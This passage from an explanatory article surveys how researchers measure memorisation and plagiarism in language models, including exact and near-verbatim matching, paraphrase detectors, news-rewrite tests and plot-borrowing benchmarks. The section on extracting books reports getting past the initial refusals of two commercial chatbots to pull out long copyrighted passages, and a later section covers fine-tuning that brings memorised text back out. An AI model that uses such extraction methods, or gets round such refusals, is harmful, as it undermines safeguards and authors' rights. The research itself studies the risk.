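These were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained further to answer requests. Barmina and colleagues warn against assuming that chatbots behave the same way, since the extra training could make copying either more or less common.

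Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, tested a small Danish and English model they had trained mainly on instructions and answers. Even when they tried to extract training text, they found matches of 50 tokens or more in at most 0.015% of the training documents. Many of the matches were mathematical formulas, and others came from a popular children's song.

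## Near-exact copying: the same passage with small changes

Every figure in the previous section came from a search for identical strings, and a single changed word breaks such a string in two. Here is the opening of *Moby-Dick* with every eighth word replaced:

> Call me Ishmael. Some years ago—never *ask* how long precisely—having little or no *cash* in my purse, and nothing particular to *keep* me on shore, I thought I would *drift* about a little and see the watery *side* of the world.

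Anyone who knows the novel would recognise this passage at once. Only five of its 43 words are new (Melville wrote "mind", "money", "interest", "sail" and "part"). But its overlap rate is zero, because the rate counts only exact matches of at least 50 characters and the longest one here is 40.

### Two scores that allow for changes

One solution is to allow gaps. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, whether or not other words come in between. A program finds its length by filling in a table, where L(i, j) is the answer for the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other:

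L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if the last word of each part is the same

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), if it isn't

The table starts at zero because an empty text shares no words with any other text. For the altered *Moby-Dick*, the final entry is 38, the number of words that stayed the same.

ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, turns this length into a score between 0 and 1:

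ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS ÷ (words in the output + words in the source)

The altered opening scores 76 ÷ 86, or 0.88, and an exact copy would score 1.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program fills in a similar table:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c

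Here c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. Turning i words into an empty text takes i deletions. The altered opening is five edits from Melville's.

Both scores can mislead. ROUGE-L ignores how scattered the shared words are, so it can give a high score to sentences that merely have similar grammar, which are common in news prose. For example, the invented sentences "The mayor of Ostrey said on Tuesday that the bridge would reopen in the spring" and "The captain of Racing said on Friday that the striker would return in the autumn" share nine of their 15 words in the same order. They score 0.60, although neither was copied from the other.

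Real copying can also score very low. If a model copies a 100-word paragraph word for word into a 2,000-word story, ROUGE-L between the story and the paragraph is below 0.10. If it swaps the two halves of a passage, ROUGE-L falls to about 0.5, and the edit distance can be almost as large as for an unrelated text. Both scores also count a synonym as a wrong word, so they are of little use for detecting paraphrase.

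### How much of a book a model returned

These weaknesses matter most with long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, wanted to know how much of a whole novel a commercial chatbot had returned, and they devised a measure they call near-verbatim recall. It has four steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search the text on either side of it in the same way, and so on. This produces a list of matching blocks that come in the same order in both texts.
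2. Join neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Discard any block that still has fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps differ by at most three. Discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divide by the length of the book.

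The count never includes words in the gaps between blocks. In one 150-word passage of *Frankenstein*, trivial formatting differences had split the model's copy into six blocks. The procedure joined them into one block, which counts as 141 words.

In the altered *Moby-Dick*, step 2 closes all the one-word gaps and leaves a block of 38 matching words, which step 3 discards as too short. If the pattern of changes continued for about 115 words, the block would survive. Ahmed and colleagues set the minimum length this high because they preferred missing some real copies to counting coincidences. Their method also misses passages that a model reproduces in the wrong order.

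The researchers ran the experiment in August and September 2025 on four models then on sale. They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that an earlier study of open models had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised well. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly, then only asked it to go on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so their results show what they produced after the researchers got past the refusals.

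Claude reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 76.8%, Grok 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But in most of the tests on books still in copyright, the models reproduced 10% or less. None of them got past the opening of Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*. The same happened, as the researchers expected, with a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training.

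A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. The table gives the length in words of the longest near-verbatim passage that each model returned from four of the books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
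| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

These results don't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model separately and mostly report a single run. GPT-4.1's figures are low partly because it always stopped within the first chapter. When the researchers restarted it from the first sentence of each later chapter, they recovered more text.

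GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* even though it did continue the book. It wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a character in the novel, fights the icy creatures called the Others. The characters and the situation are George R. R. Martin's but the sentences aren't, so the scene doesn't count as near-verbatim copying.

### The chance of any close variant

One output shows only one of the things a model might have written. For models whose weights are public, researchers can calculate the chance of an exact copy from the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all the close variants as well:

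chance of a near-verbatim copy = sum of the probabilities of every continuation within five edits of the true one

They gave a model 50 tokens of a text and looked at the next 50. The probabilities of all the near-copies can't be added up in full, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two of the 50. Sampling is slow too, since it takes about 100,000 attempts to reliably estimate a probability of one in a thousand.

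The method is a form of beam search. At each step, the program extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most likely of the resulting 800 candidates. At the last step, it takes all 800, discards those more than five edits from the true text, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound because the program may have dropped some close variants earlier.

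The search probably doesn't drop many of the important continuations. For a 50-token continuation to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance, its tokens must have an average probability of about 87% (as a geometric mean), so it can rarely depart from the model's most likely tokens. The whole search takes about as much compute as 20 samples.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of producing either the exact text or a close variant. Checking only for exact copies would therefore miss most of the cases where the model closely reproduces the passage.

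The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The first two rows of the table use a single output, in which the model chose the most likely token at each step. The last two rows count a passage if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning it.

| How the passage counts as copied | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Single output, exact match | 0.61% |
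| Single output, up to five edits | 1.62% |
| One-in-a-thousand chance, exact match | 1.42% |
| One-in-a-thousand chance, up to five edits | 2.57% |

The most common test in this field, which checks a single output for an exact match, found less than a quarter as much copying as the most tolerant test. All the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model's training, so the more tolerant tests were not just counting coincidental matches.

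Of the 4,324 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B could return, 1,606 met the threshold only when close variants counted. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero, because at some point the right token was not among the 40 the program allowed. Many of the differences are tiny. A typical one is an added space after a dash, "money— that" instead of "money—that", which a reader would still call an exact copy. Exact matching therefore misses some passages only because of typography, and Cooper and colleagues don't separate these from passages with real changes of wording.

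### Plot summaries that lead to stored text

All these tests began with the book's own words, but someone who wants a new story is more likely to describe a plot. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* examines whether a description can also bring out memorised text. The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. They then gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training in turning the summaries back into the excerpts. They tested each model on summaries of 81 books left out of the extra training, asking for each excerpt 100 times.

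Before the extra training, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After extra training only on Haruki Murakami's books, it produced long passages by other writers. Single outputs contained 425 consecutive words of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, 394 of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 354 of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*. Murakami's books don't contain these passages, so GPT-4o must have learned them before the extra training.

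The researchers also tried other texts for the extra training and tested the results on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. Simple machine-written stories did not work, and GPT-4o's longest run stayed at 18 words, the same as with no extra training. The researchers' explanation is that the models' original training almost certainly included Woolf, and that further training on familiar text makes other stored text easier to recall. That is plausible, but literary novels also differ from simple machine-written stories in other ways.

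The models often returned a passage from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words. The returned passages were 4.4 times as likely as expected by chance to be among the tenth of the book closest in meaning to the prompt. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

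The researchers conclude that models store text by association, so a description of a scene can lead a model to reproduce an author's wording for a similar one. If so, a user might receive a published passage after describing something that merely resembles it. But every prompt also named the author and asked for that author's style, and the summaries kept the characters' names, so the experiment doesn't show how much the plot contributed to the copying.

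### The dispute over coverage

The study's best-known claim is that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers call this measure book memorisation coverage. A word of the book counts as covered if it is in a run of at least five words that also appears in any output, after the researchers remove runs that repeat five words of the prompt.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine and rejects the coverage figures. Cooper also worked on both of the near-verbatim studies described above and so has a rival measure, but the objections are specific enough to check:

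- Five words are too few. Researchers normally ask for 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they attribute a match to memory. "Two cups on the table" could be in any novel.
- The summaries give away wording. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and going "down to the marsh", and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". All eight words match the book, yet the prompt supplied most of them. Removing five-word overlaps doesn't catch this.
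- Nobody ran the procedure on books the models had never seen, which would show how much coverage comes from guessing and from the summaries.
- The synthetic control doesn't come out near zero. After extra training on machine-written stories, GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before.

The amount of output also makes chance matches more likely. A hundred attempts at every excerpt produce about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

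Cooper complained that the study did not say how long the matches were. The current version does, and its figures mostly support the objection. In the tests on other authors, coverage averaged 48.5% of a book, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Roughly 3% of an average book was therefore in runs long enough to be hard to dispute. Coverage can be substantial even without long runs. GPT-4o's coverage of Han Kang's *Human Acts* was 25%, but its longest run was 15 words. In *Coraline*, by contrast, runs of 50 words or more made up 68.9% of the whole book.

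The present version also tests how much overlap arises by chance. When the researchers scored books against outputs meant for other, unrelated books, coverage averaged 11.1%, far below the main results. This accounts for common phrases but not for wording leaked from the summaries, because those outputs came from summaries of a different book. Another check found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and how long the copied passage was. That is reassuring about the long passages, which Cooper doesn't dispute, but is weak evidence about the five-word ones. A test on novels published after the models' training would settle most of the argument.

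### From famous books to ordinary requests

These percentages don't measure how likely a request for a short story is to return somebody else's. Ahmed and colleagues picked mostly books that another model was known to have memorised, asked for the exact text, and kept asking, sometimes for hundreds of turns. The *Gatsby* calculations start from 50 tokens of the novel itself. In the plot-summary study, the long passages came from models with special extra training, which most chatbot users will never use.

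The test in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that comes closest to an ordinary request used GPT-4o before its extra training. The prompt included a detailed summary, the author's name and an instruction to imitate the style, which is much more help towards copying than most users give. Coverage averaged about 7%, less than the 11% that the later chance test produced with the specially trained models, and no run was longer than 26 words. This agrees with the low rates of exact copying in generated stories in the previous section.

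But those rates, and the 26-word limit, count only identical words. A story that followed a published one as closely as the altered *Moby-Dick* follows Melville could pass both tests, and none of these studies looked for such copies in answers to ordinary requests. They also concentrated on books and encyclopedia articles. For news, Cooper reproduces an earlier result in which ChatGPT, after extra training, returned pieces of *New York Times* articles. That shows the model stored some news text, but not how often it answers a request for a news report with an old one that has a few words changed.

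## Paraphrased sentences and borrowed ideas

Xie and colleagues found GPT-3's retold stories by searching the web by hand, but Jooyoung Lee and colleagues had already built an automatic detector for reworded copying. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, a 2022 paper that appeared at a conference in 2023, describes the detector. Lee's team tested it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, because it was the newest model whose training data outsiders had re-created. The original data held over 8 million web pages, and the re-creation is called OpenWebText.

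### Paraphrase and idea plagiarism

Lee and colleagues define paraphrase plagiarism as disguising a sentence by replacing words with synonyms, changing the word order, or translating it into another language and back. Idea plagiarism condenses a long passage or expands a short one while keeping its main content. A story can also borrow a plot or characters without following any particular passage, and detecting this takes different tests.

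Their clearest example of paraphrase comes from a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on COVID-19 research papers. It wrote that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure increased the risk of severe illness, and that heart disease also increased the risk of death. A paper in its training data makes almost the same claims in the opposite order. In an example of idea plagiarism, the same model used several sentences to list symptoms and related illnesses that a paper had listed in two sentences.

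Other labels are doubtful. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on patents described a control system with a processor and a storage device holding instructions for it. The researchers label this as idea plagiarism of a sentence about a system with "a memory having stored thereon instructions". But any computer fits that description, and software patents routinely include such a sentence. In another pair, labelled as paraphrase, GPT-2 wrote a photo caption about Donald Trump's family arriving at a New Year's Eve party at Mar-a-Lago. The supposed source is a caption about the family flying to Florida. The people and the destination match but the event doesn't. GPT-2 may have been repeating the caption of a real party photograph, in which case the detector found the wrong source.

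### Retrieve, then align

Comparing every generated sentence with millions of web pages would take too long, so the detector narrows the search first.

1. **Retrieval.** A search engine ranks all the training documents by their similarity to the generated text and keeps the top ten. It uses a formula called BM25, which in simplified form is:

   score = sum, over the words in the generated text, of rarity × f ÷ (f + k)

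Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k is a constant adjusted for the document's length. A rare shared word such as "footbridge" adds much more than "Tuesday", and a word's tenth repetition adds little.

2. **Alignment.** The detector then runs the program that won the 2014 contest at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in plagiarism detection and related tasks. The program reduces words to their stems and turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one per word, with higher numbers for rarer words. It compares two sentences partly by the cosine of their lists:

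   cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 for sentences with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for sentences with no word in common. The program joins neighbouring pairs of similar sentences and discards short or overlapping passages.

3. **Extra checks on paraphrases.** When the researchers inspected 200 results by hand, only 51% of the paraphrase labels were right. Some of the pairs differed by one character, and others were alike except for a date or a figure. So they added a classifier that estimates the probability that two sentences mean the same, and kept pairs between 0.5 and 0.998. The upper limit removes near-duplicates. The two sentences must also contain exactly the same named entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers.

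4. **Length.** The passage must have at least 150 characters in both texts. Verbatim copying needs a shared string of at least 256.

The detector accepts a whole passage if one pair of sentences passes the third step. This may be why it accepted the Trump captions, since only one of them contains a date.

The bigger weakness is the order of the steps. Retrieval and alignment both count shared words, so they discard a thorough paraphrase before it reaches the classifier that might have detected it.

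### What the detector found in GPT-2

The researchers used 10,000 texts for each combination of four sizes of GPT-2 and three sampling methods, or 120,000 in total. They gave GPT-2 no request, only a marker that opens a new document. The detector found 1,193 distinct copied passages, of which 388 were verbatim copies, 507 were paraphrases and 298 were cases of idea plagiarism. A search for identical strings would have missed about two-thirds of these passages.

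They also trained the smallest GPT-2 further on three collections: patent claims, COVID-19 papers and abstracts of scientific papers. The table shows the share of texts with each kind of copying. "No limit" means the model could choose any token next, while top-k sampling allowed only the 40 most likely. The rows for GPT-2 itself presumably also refer to the smallest size.

| Model | Compared with | Sampling | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
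|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | No limit | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | Top-k | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | Top-p | 0.70% | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Patent model | OpenWebText | Top-k | 0% | 1.71% | 1.61% |
| Patent model | Patent claims | Top-k | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| COVID-19 model | OpenWebText | Top-k | 0% | 0.79% | 1.22% |
| COVID-19 model | COVID-19 papers | Top-k | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |
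| Abstracts model | OpenWebText | Top-k | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Abstracts model | Scientific abstracts | Top-k | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The further training almost eliminated verbatim copying from OpenWebText, but two of the three models paraphrased it more than GPT-2 had. The COVID-19 model also copied and paraphrased the new papers it was trained on. Most of its verbatim copies were boilerplate, such as a copyright statement from the medical publisher BMJ that appeared 588 times in the papers.

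Some of the matches counted as paraphrase probably weren't copied. Of the patent model's 10,000 texts, 171 matched general web pages, but only two matched the patent claims it had just been trained on. Stock patent language that also appears on web pages would explain many of the 171, as in the example about the computer memory. The COVID-19 papers resembled one another more than twice as closely as the patents or the abstracts did, so an accurate sentence about the disease was likely to match one of them whether or not the model had memorised it. The study didn't compare the model's texts with papers that people wrote on the same subjects, which would have shown how much of the 5.48% was ordinary overlap.

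The whole project covered 210,000 texts, according to Penn State's *Beyond memorization*, the university's summary, which adds that the results apply only to GPT-2.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Precision is the share of a detector's finds that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine cases that it finds. Together they give an estimate of the true number:

true cases = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

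Of the 10,000 texts GPT-2 generated with top-k sampling, the detector flagged 38 for idea plagiarism. Its precision for this type was 0.62, so about 24 of the 38 were genuine. Its recall was 0.30, so the total number of genuine cases was about 79. The corrected rate is therefore 0.79%, about twice the reported 0.38%.

The estimate depends on the detector's precision and recall being similar for these 38 texts. The precision comes from the hand check, which included only about 50 idea cases, so its 95% range is about 0.48 to 0.74, which puts the estimate between about 61 and 94. The recall was measured on summaries of web pages written by other programs. Those summaries are shorter than their sources, whereas GPT-2's flagged texts were often longer. On a second test set, from an older PAN contest, recall was 0.41, which lowers the estimate to 57. Both tests gave the detector the right source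 document, so they don't account for sources that the retrieval step would have missed. Including those would raise the estimate.

Lee and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because the detector misses many cases. By the formula above, the true number exceeds the flagged number only if precision is higher than recall. Precision is clearly higher for idea plagiarism, but for paraphrase the difference is small (0.88 against 0.785). At those rates, the 32 texts flagged under top-k sampling imply about 36 true ones. If precision were 0.76, which is consistent with a check of 50 cases, there would be about 31, fewer than the number flagged.

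But the precision figure also depends on what the people checking counted as genuine. If they accepted pairs like the one about the computer memory, the figure is too high. The counts may well be lower bounds on how often GPT-2's text resembled a training passage in content, but not on how often it reused a particular source.

### Searching for meaning instead of words

Newer detectors compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so the cosine formula compares meaning rather than vocabulary. "The barge struck the bridge" and "a boat hit the crossing" should get a high similarity score, although they share almost no words.

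Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the complete pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, for text similar in meaning to the models' outputs. They embedded the data in pieces of 512 tokens and retrieved the 100 pieces closest to each output. A slower, more precise model then compared shorter stretches of the output with these pieces. Embedding the data took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the embeddings fill about 20 terabytes.

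Human writing that was certainly not in the training data also scored as similar to it, because people often write about the same things. So the researchers divided each model's score by the typical score of new human text of the same kind. A result of 1 means the model's text is as similar to its training data as new human text is. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued documents that people had written, but the models scored higher when they wrote without any context.

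High scores are not a sign of plagiarism, however. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model answered that it isn't harmful. That answer scored 4.88, far above the human reference, because it is commonplace. Davydov and colleagues warn that their scores are not a tool for identifying memorised content.

Another approach looks for words with similar meanings in the same order. *SoftMatcha* (2025) gives each word its own embedding, so a search for "barge struck the footbridge" can also find "boat hit the footbridge". It searched 3.4 billion words in under a tenth of a second. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends this to trillions of words by using a suffix array, the alphabetical index behind the exact searches described earlier. The method returns every match, whereas its developers say a search by text embeddings captures only broad topics. But it will probably miss a paraphrase that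 rearranges the sentence.

Researchers also ask a language model to judge whether one text copies another. The model can follow a rearranged argument, but someone has to supply the right source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested such judges on AI-written research proposals, with and without access to the source. One proposal, on measuring a chatbot's uncertainty, closely followed a published paper under a new name. The paper's authors confirmed this. Experts who had reviewed the proposal in an earlier study had missed it, probably because nobody had asked them to look for sources. *PlagBench* found that language models generally have difficulty recognising plagiarism by summary, the type closest to a borrowed idea.

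### Error rates on retold text

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which language models paraphrased paragraphs from one scientific paper and the organisers inserted them into another. Detectors then received both papers. The best one, which used embeddings, found 83% of the plagiarised paragraphs, but only 45% of what it flagged was plagiarised. Two other embedding detectors flagged non-plagiarised paragraphs that a language model had merely reworded more often than they flagged plagiarised ones. The organisers had paired papers on similar subjects, so their paragraphs looked alike.

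*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested the retrieval step. Language models merged two to four papers into a new one, and the detectors had to find the originals among 100,000 papers. BM25, a keyword search method, placed 58% of the sources in its top ten, against 45% for an embedding search. Technical terms survive paraphrasing, and BM25 gives them extra weight. The winning team searched for each sentence separately with both methods and found 85% of the sources.

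This suggests that Lee and colleagues missed some sources when they used BM25 to search whole texts in a collection about 80 times as large. They had checked for this by retrieving 30 documents instead of ten, which hardly changed the share of texts that the detector flagged. But their aligner, like BM25, relies on shared words, so it would probably have failed to recognise a thoroughly reworded source even if the search had found it.

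In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had three language models rewrite each of 200 news articles as a different newspaper might report it, keeping every name and number. A standard detector that looks for shared five-word runs caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the rewrites. The table shows how other methods did on the rewrites by Microsoft's phi4 when each method was set to flag 5% of a set of comparison articles. The last column gives the chance that a rewrite scores as closer to the original than an independent report of the same event does.

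| Method | Rewrites caught | Rewrite ranked above independent report |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 46% | 87% |
| Embeddings (Google's Gemini embedding 001) | 61% | 97% |
| Weighted word counts | 64% | 98% |
| Embeddings (GTE-large) | 75% | 94% |
| Shared named entities | 91% | 99% |

The 5% is probably optimistic. Of the 40 comparison articles the researchers checked, 21 were about a different event and only 11 were independent reports of the same one. The last column is a stricter test because it uses 100 pairs that two people separately labelled as independent reports.

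Retold fiction is harder to test because people disagree about what makes two stories alike. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) gave systems a short plot summary and asked which of two others was closer to it. In their sample question, a woman loses her purse and a man returns it. The correct match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns a lost engagement ring, not one in which the owner of a lost backpack finds it. The best system, which used a language model as judge, was right 78% of the time, and the best embedding system was right 72% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The organisers kept only questions on which two language models disagreed, so these figures understate performance on easy cases. The organisers estimated that a single human annotator was also right about 78% of the time. The test measures how similar plots are, but detecting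 copying also requires showing that one story came from the other.

### Two reports of one event

Named entities did best in the news test because of how journalists work. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or another figure. Metales and colleagues measure this as novelty:

novelty = entities in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all entities in the later report

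The method treats the later report as a copy if its novelty, the share of its entities that are new, is below 0.4. Suppose one report of an invented barge accident mentions Ostrey, Tuesday and 400 tonnes. A rewrite that mentions only those three entities has a novelty of 0. An independent report that also names the barge's owner, its captain and a local parent has a novelty of 0.5, because three of its six entities are new. The method wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports as a copy.

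The novelty measure is less reliable when the rewriter adds or changes details. When the researchers told phi4 to invent a few names, numbers or quotations, the share of rewrites it caught fell from 91% to 74%. It flagged only 11 of 63 articles (17%) that journalists had based on the same agency story, press release or other source as an earlier article. The median novelty of those 63 articles was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 of the independent reports. GPT-3's story about Racing Santander, which got the captain, stadium and opponents wrong, would also have gained novelty from its errors, so a badly remembered report can look like original reporting.

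Comparing embeddings can wrongly flag independent news reports as paraphrases. Reports of the same event share people, places, numbers and official statements, so their embeddings lie close together even when neither writer has seen the other's work. The problem grows with the size of the reference corpus. Suppose the corpus holds 50 independent reports of an event, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of such reports. If its errors are independent, it will match an accurate new story to at least one of them about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), even if none of them was the story's source.

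A good paraphrase detector would also flag news written by people. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages, using publication times to identify the likely source of each reused sentence. It found reuse in 52% of the Slovenian agency's articles, mostly as paraphrase or as material combined from several sources. A chatbot with paraphrase flagged in half of its news stories would therefore be reusing material no more often than this agency.

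## Borrowed plots and characters in fiction

News reports of the same event have to share its facts, but novelists invent their events. So if a story has the same characters doing the same things as in a published novel, its writer almost certainly knew the novel or something derived from it. The sentences can be entirely new, as in GPT-4.1's scene with Ser Waymar from *A Game of Thrones*.

In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured how much language models borrow plots and characters by listing events and characters from 118 novels and counting how many appeared in stories the models wrote. They chose events and characters because American courts have considered both when deciding whether one story copies another.

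### From a study guide to a score

The novels are all in copyright, and each has a study guide on the website CliffsNotes with a human-written plot summary. GPT-4 turned each summary into an ordered list of twenty key events, each described in one short sentence. For Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the list starts with Scout and Jem befriending Dill and ends with Scout walking Boo Radley home. GPT-4 also listed the characters' first names, surnames and nicknames, with about nine characters per book.

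The researchers used each of the first five events as the opening of a story and asked a model to continue it as an original story of about 500 words. They worded each request in three ways, for 15 requests per book and 1,770 in all. In two of the three wordings, they told the model to keep the story distinct from existing copyrighted novels. The model always took its most likely next token, so each request produced a single story.

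Flan-T5-XL, a smaller language model from Google, then went through the story in pieces of 128 tokens and judged, for each event on the list, whether any piece contained it. A simple search found the characters' names, leaving out any character whose name was already in the request. The results become two rates:

event copying = stories with more than 5 of the novel's events ÷ all stories

character copying = stories with more than 3 of its characters ÷ all stories

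To check the scoring, people read 82 of the stories and marked the events and characters themselves. The usual summary of such a comparison is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.76 for events and 0.94 for characters. (The paper's text gives 0.96 for characters, but that is the accuracy.) For events, recall was 0.87 but precision was only 0.68, so about a third of the events that Flan-T5-XL found were not there according to the human readers. At these rates, a story that only just qualifies, with six detected events, would contain four or five by a human count (6 × 0.68 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 4.7).

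### How often models copied

| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The literal column comes from a separate test on 16 books. The model continued a 200-word passage from a novel, and its text counted as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the novel's next 50 words was above 0.8.

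Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can copy plots and characters even if it rarely copies text. This is true of Llama 3 8B, but the size of the gap between the columns means little. The literal test used random passages, while the story test began at the start of the plot, the part of a novel a model is most likely to have learned, and usually named the main characters.

Literal copying fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but copying of events and characters rose. The number of stories with copied events went from about 27 to 60, and the number with copied characters went from about 25 to 80. Since there were 15 requests per book, GPT-4's 80 stories could come from as few as six very famous novels.

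The Llama figures are for base models. The chatbot version of Llama 3 70B copied events in 1.2% of its stories and characters in 4.2%. A filter against word-for-word copying hardly changed either rate in the base model. Nobody seems to have published these rates for the commercial chatbots of 2026. Russell and colleagues tested newer models, but only for shared wording, not borrowed plots. They found near-verbatim overlap in 0.07% to 0.32% of the stories.

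### Requests that give the book away

Chen and colleagues print three stories that versions of Llama 2 70B wrote from openings based on *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

| Opening in the request | What the model wrote | Events | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atticus Finch, Scout's father, has to defend Tom Robinson | The trial, the guilty verdict, and Tom's death while escaping from prison | 4 | 0 | Not counted |
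| Scout Finch narrates her childhood in Maycomb, Alabama | A memoir of summers with Jem and Dill, while Atticus defends Tom Robinson | 1 | 4 | Character copying |
| The same sentence about Scout | A horror story in which everyone in the world wakes up somewhere strange | 0 | 0 | Not counted |

The trial story is the plainest retelling of the three and even mentions "the beginning of the novel", but it doesn't count as one. Its character score is zero because Atticus, Scout and Tom were all in the request. One of its four events, Atticus agreeing to defend Tom, was in the request too. The threshold is also more likely to catch summaries than detailed retellings. A 500-word story has to rush to fit in six events from a novel, so one that retold a single chapter in detail would pass as original.

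These requests are much more specific than "write me a short story". A sentence about Scout Finch in Maycomb identifies the book for any model that knows it. The rates therefore measure how often a model continues a famous novel when given its opening situation, and they probably overstate borrowing in stories where the user mentions no book. Chen and colleagues also didn't test novels published after the models were trained, or compare the models with people, who might well bring in Jem and Dill if asked to continue a story about Scout.

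Many users name their source and want the model to borrow from it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed about half of the fiction requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations as fan fiction, meaning new stories about existing characters. One user asked for a scene between Naoto and Kanji from the video game series *Persona*. A fair count of the model's own borrowing would leave out those two characters and include any others from the game that the model added.

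### Stock plots and changed names

Plots are harder to trace to a particular book than sentences are, because thousands of books include a trial or a prison escape. CopyBench largely avoids this problem by naming the characters in its events, as in "Tom Robinson is killed while trying to escape from prison". If Flan-T5-XL, which judges whether events match, followed its instructions strictly, it would not count another character's escape.

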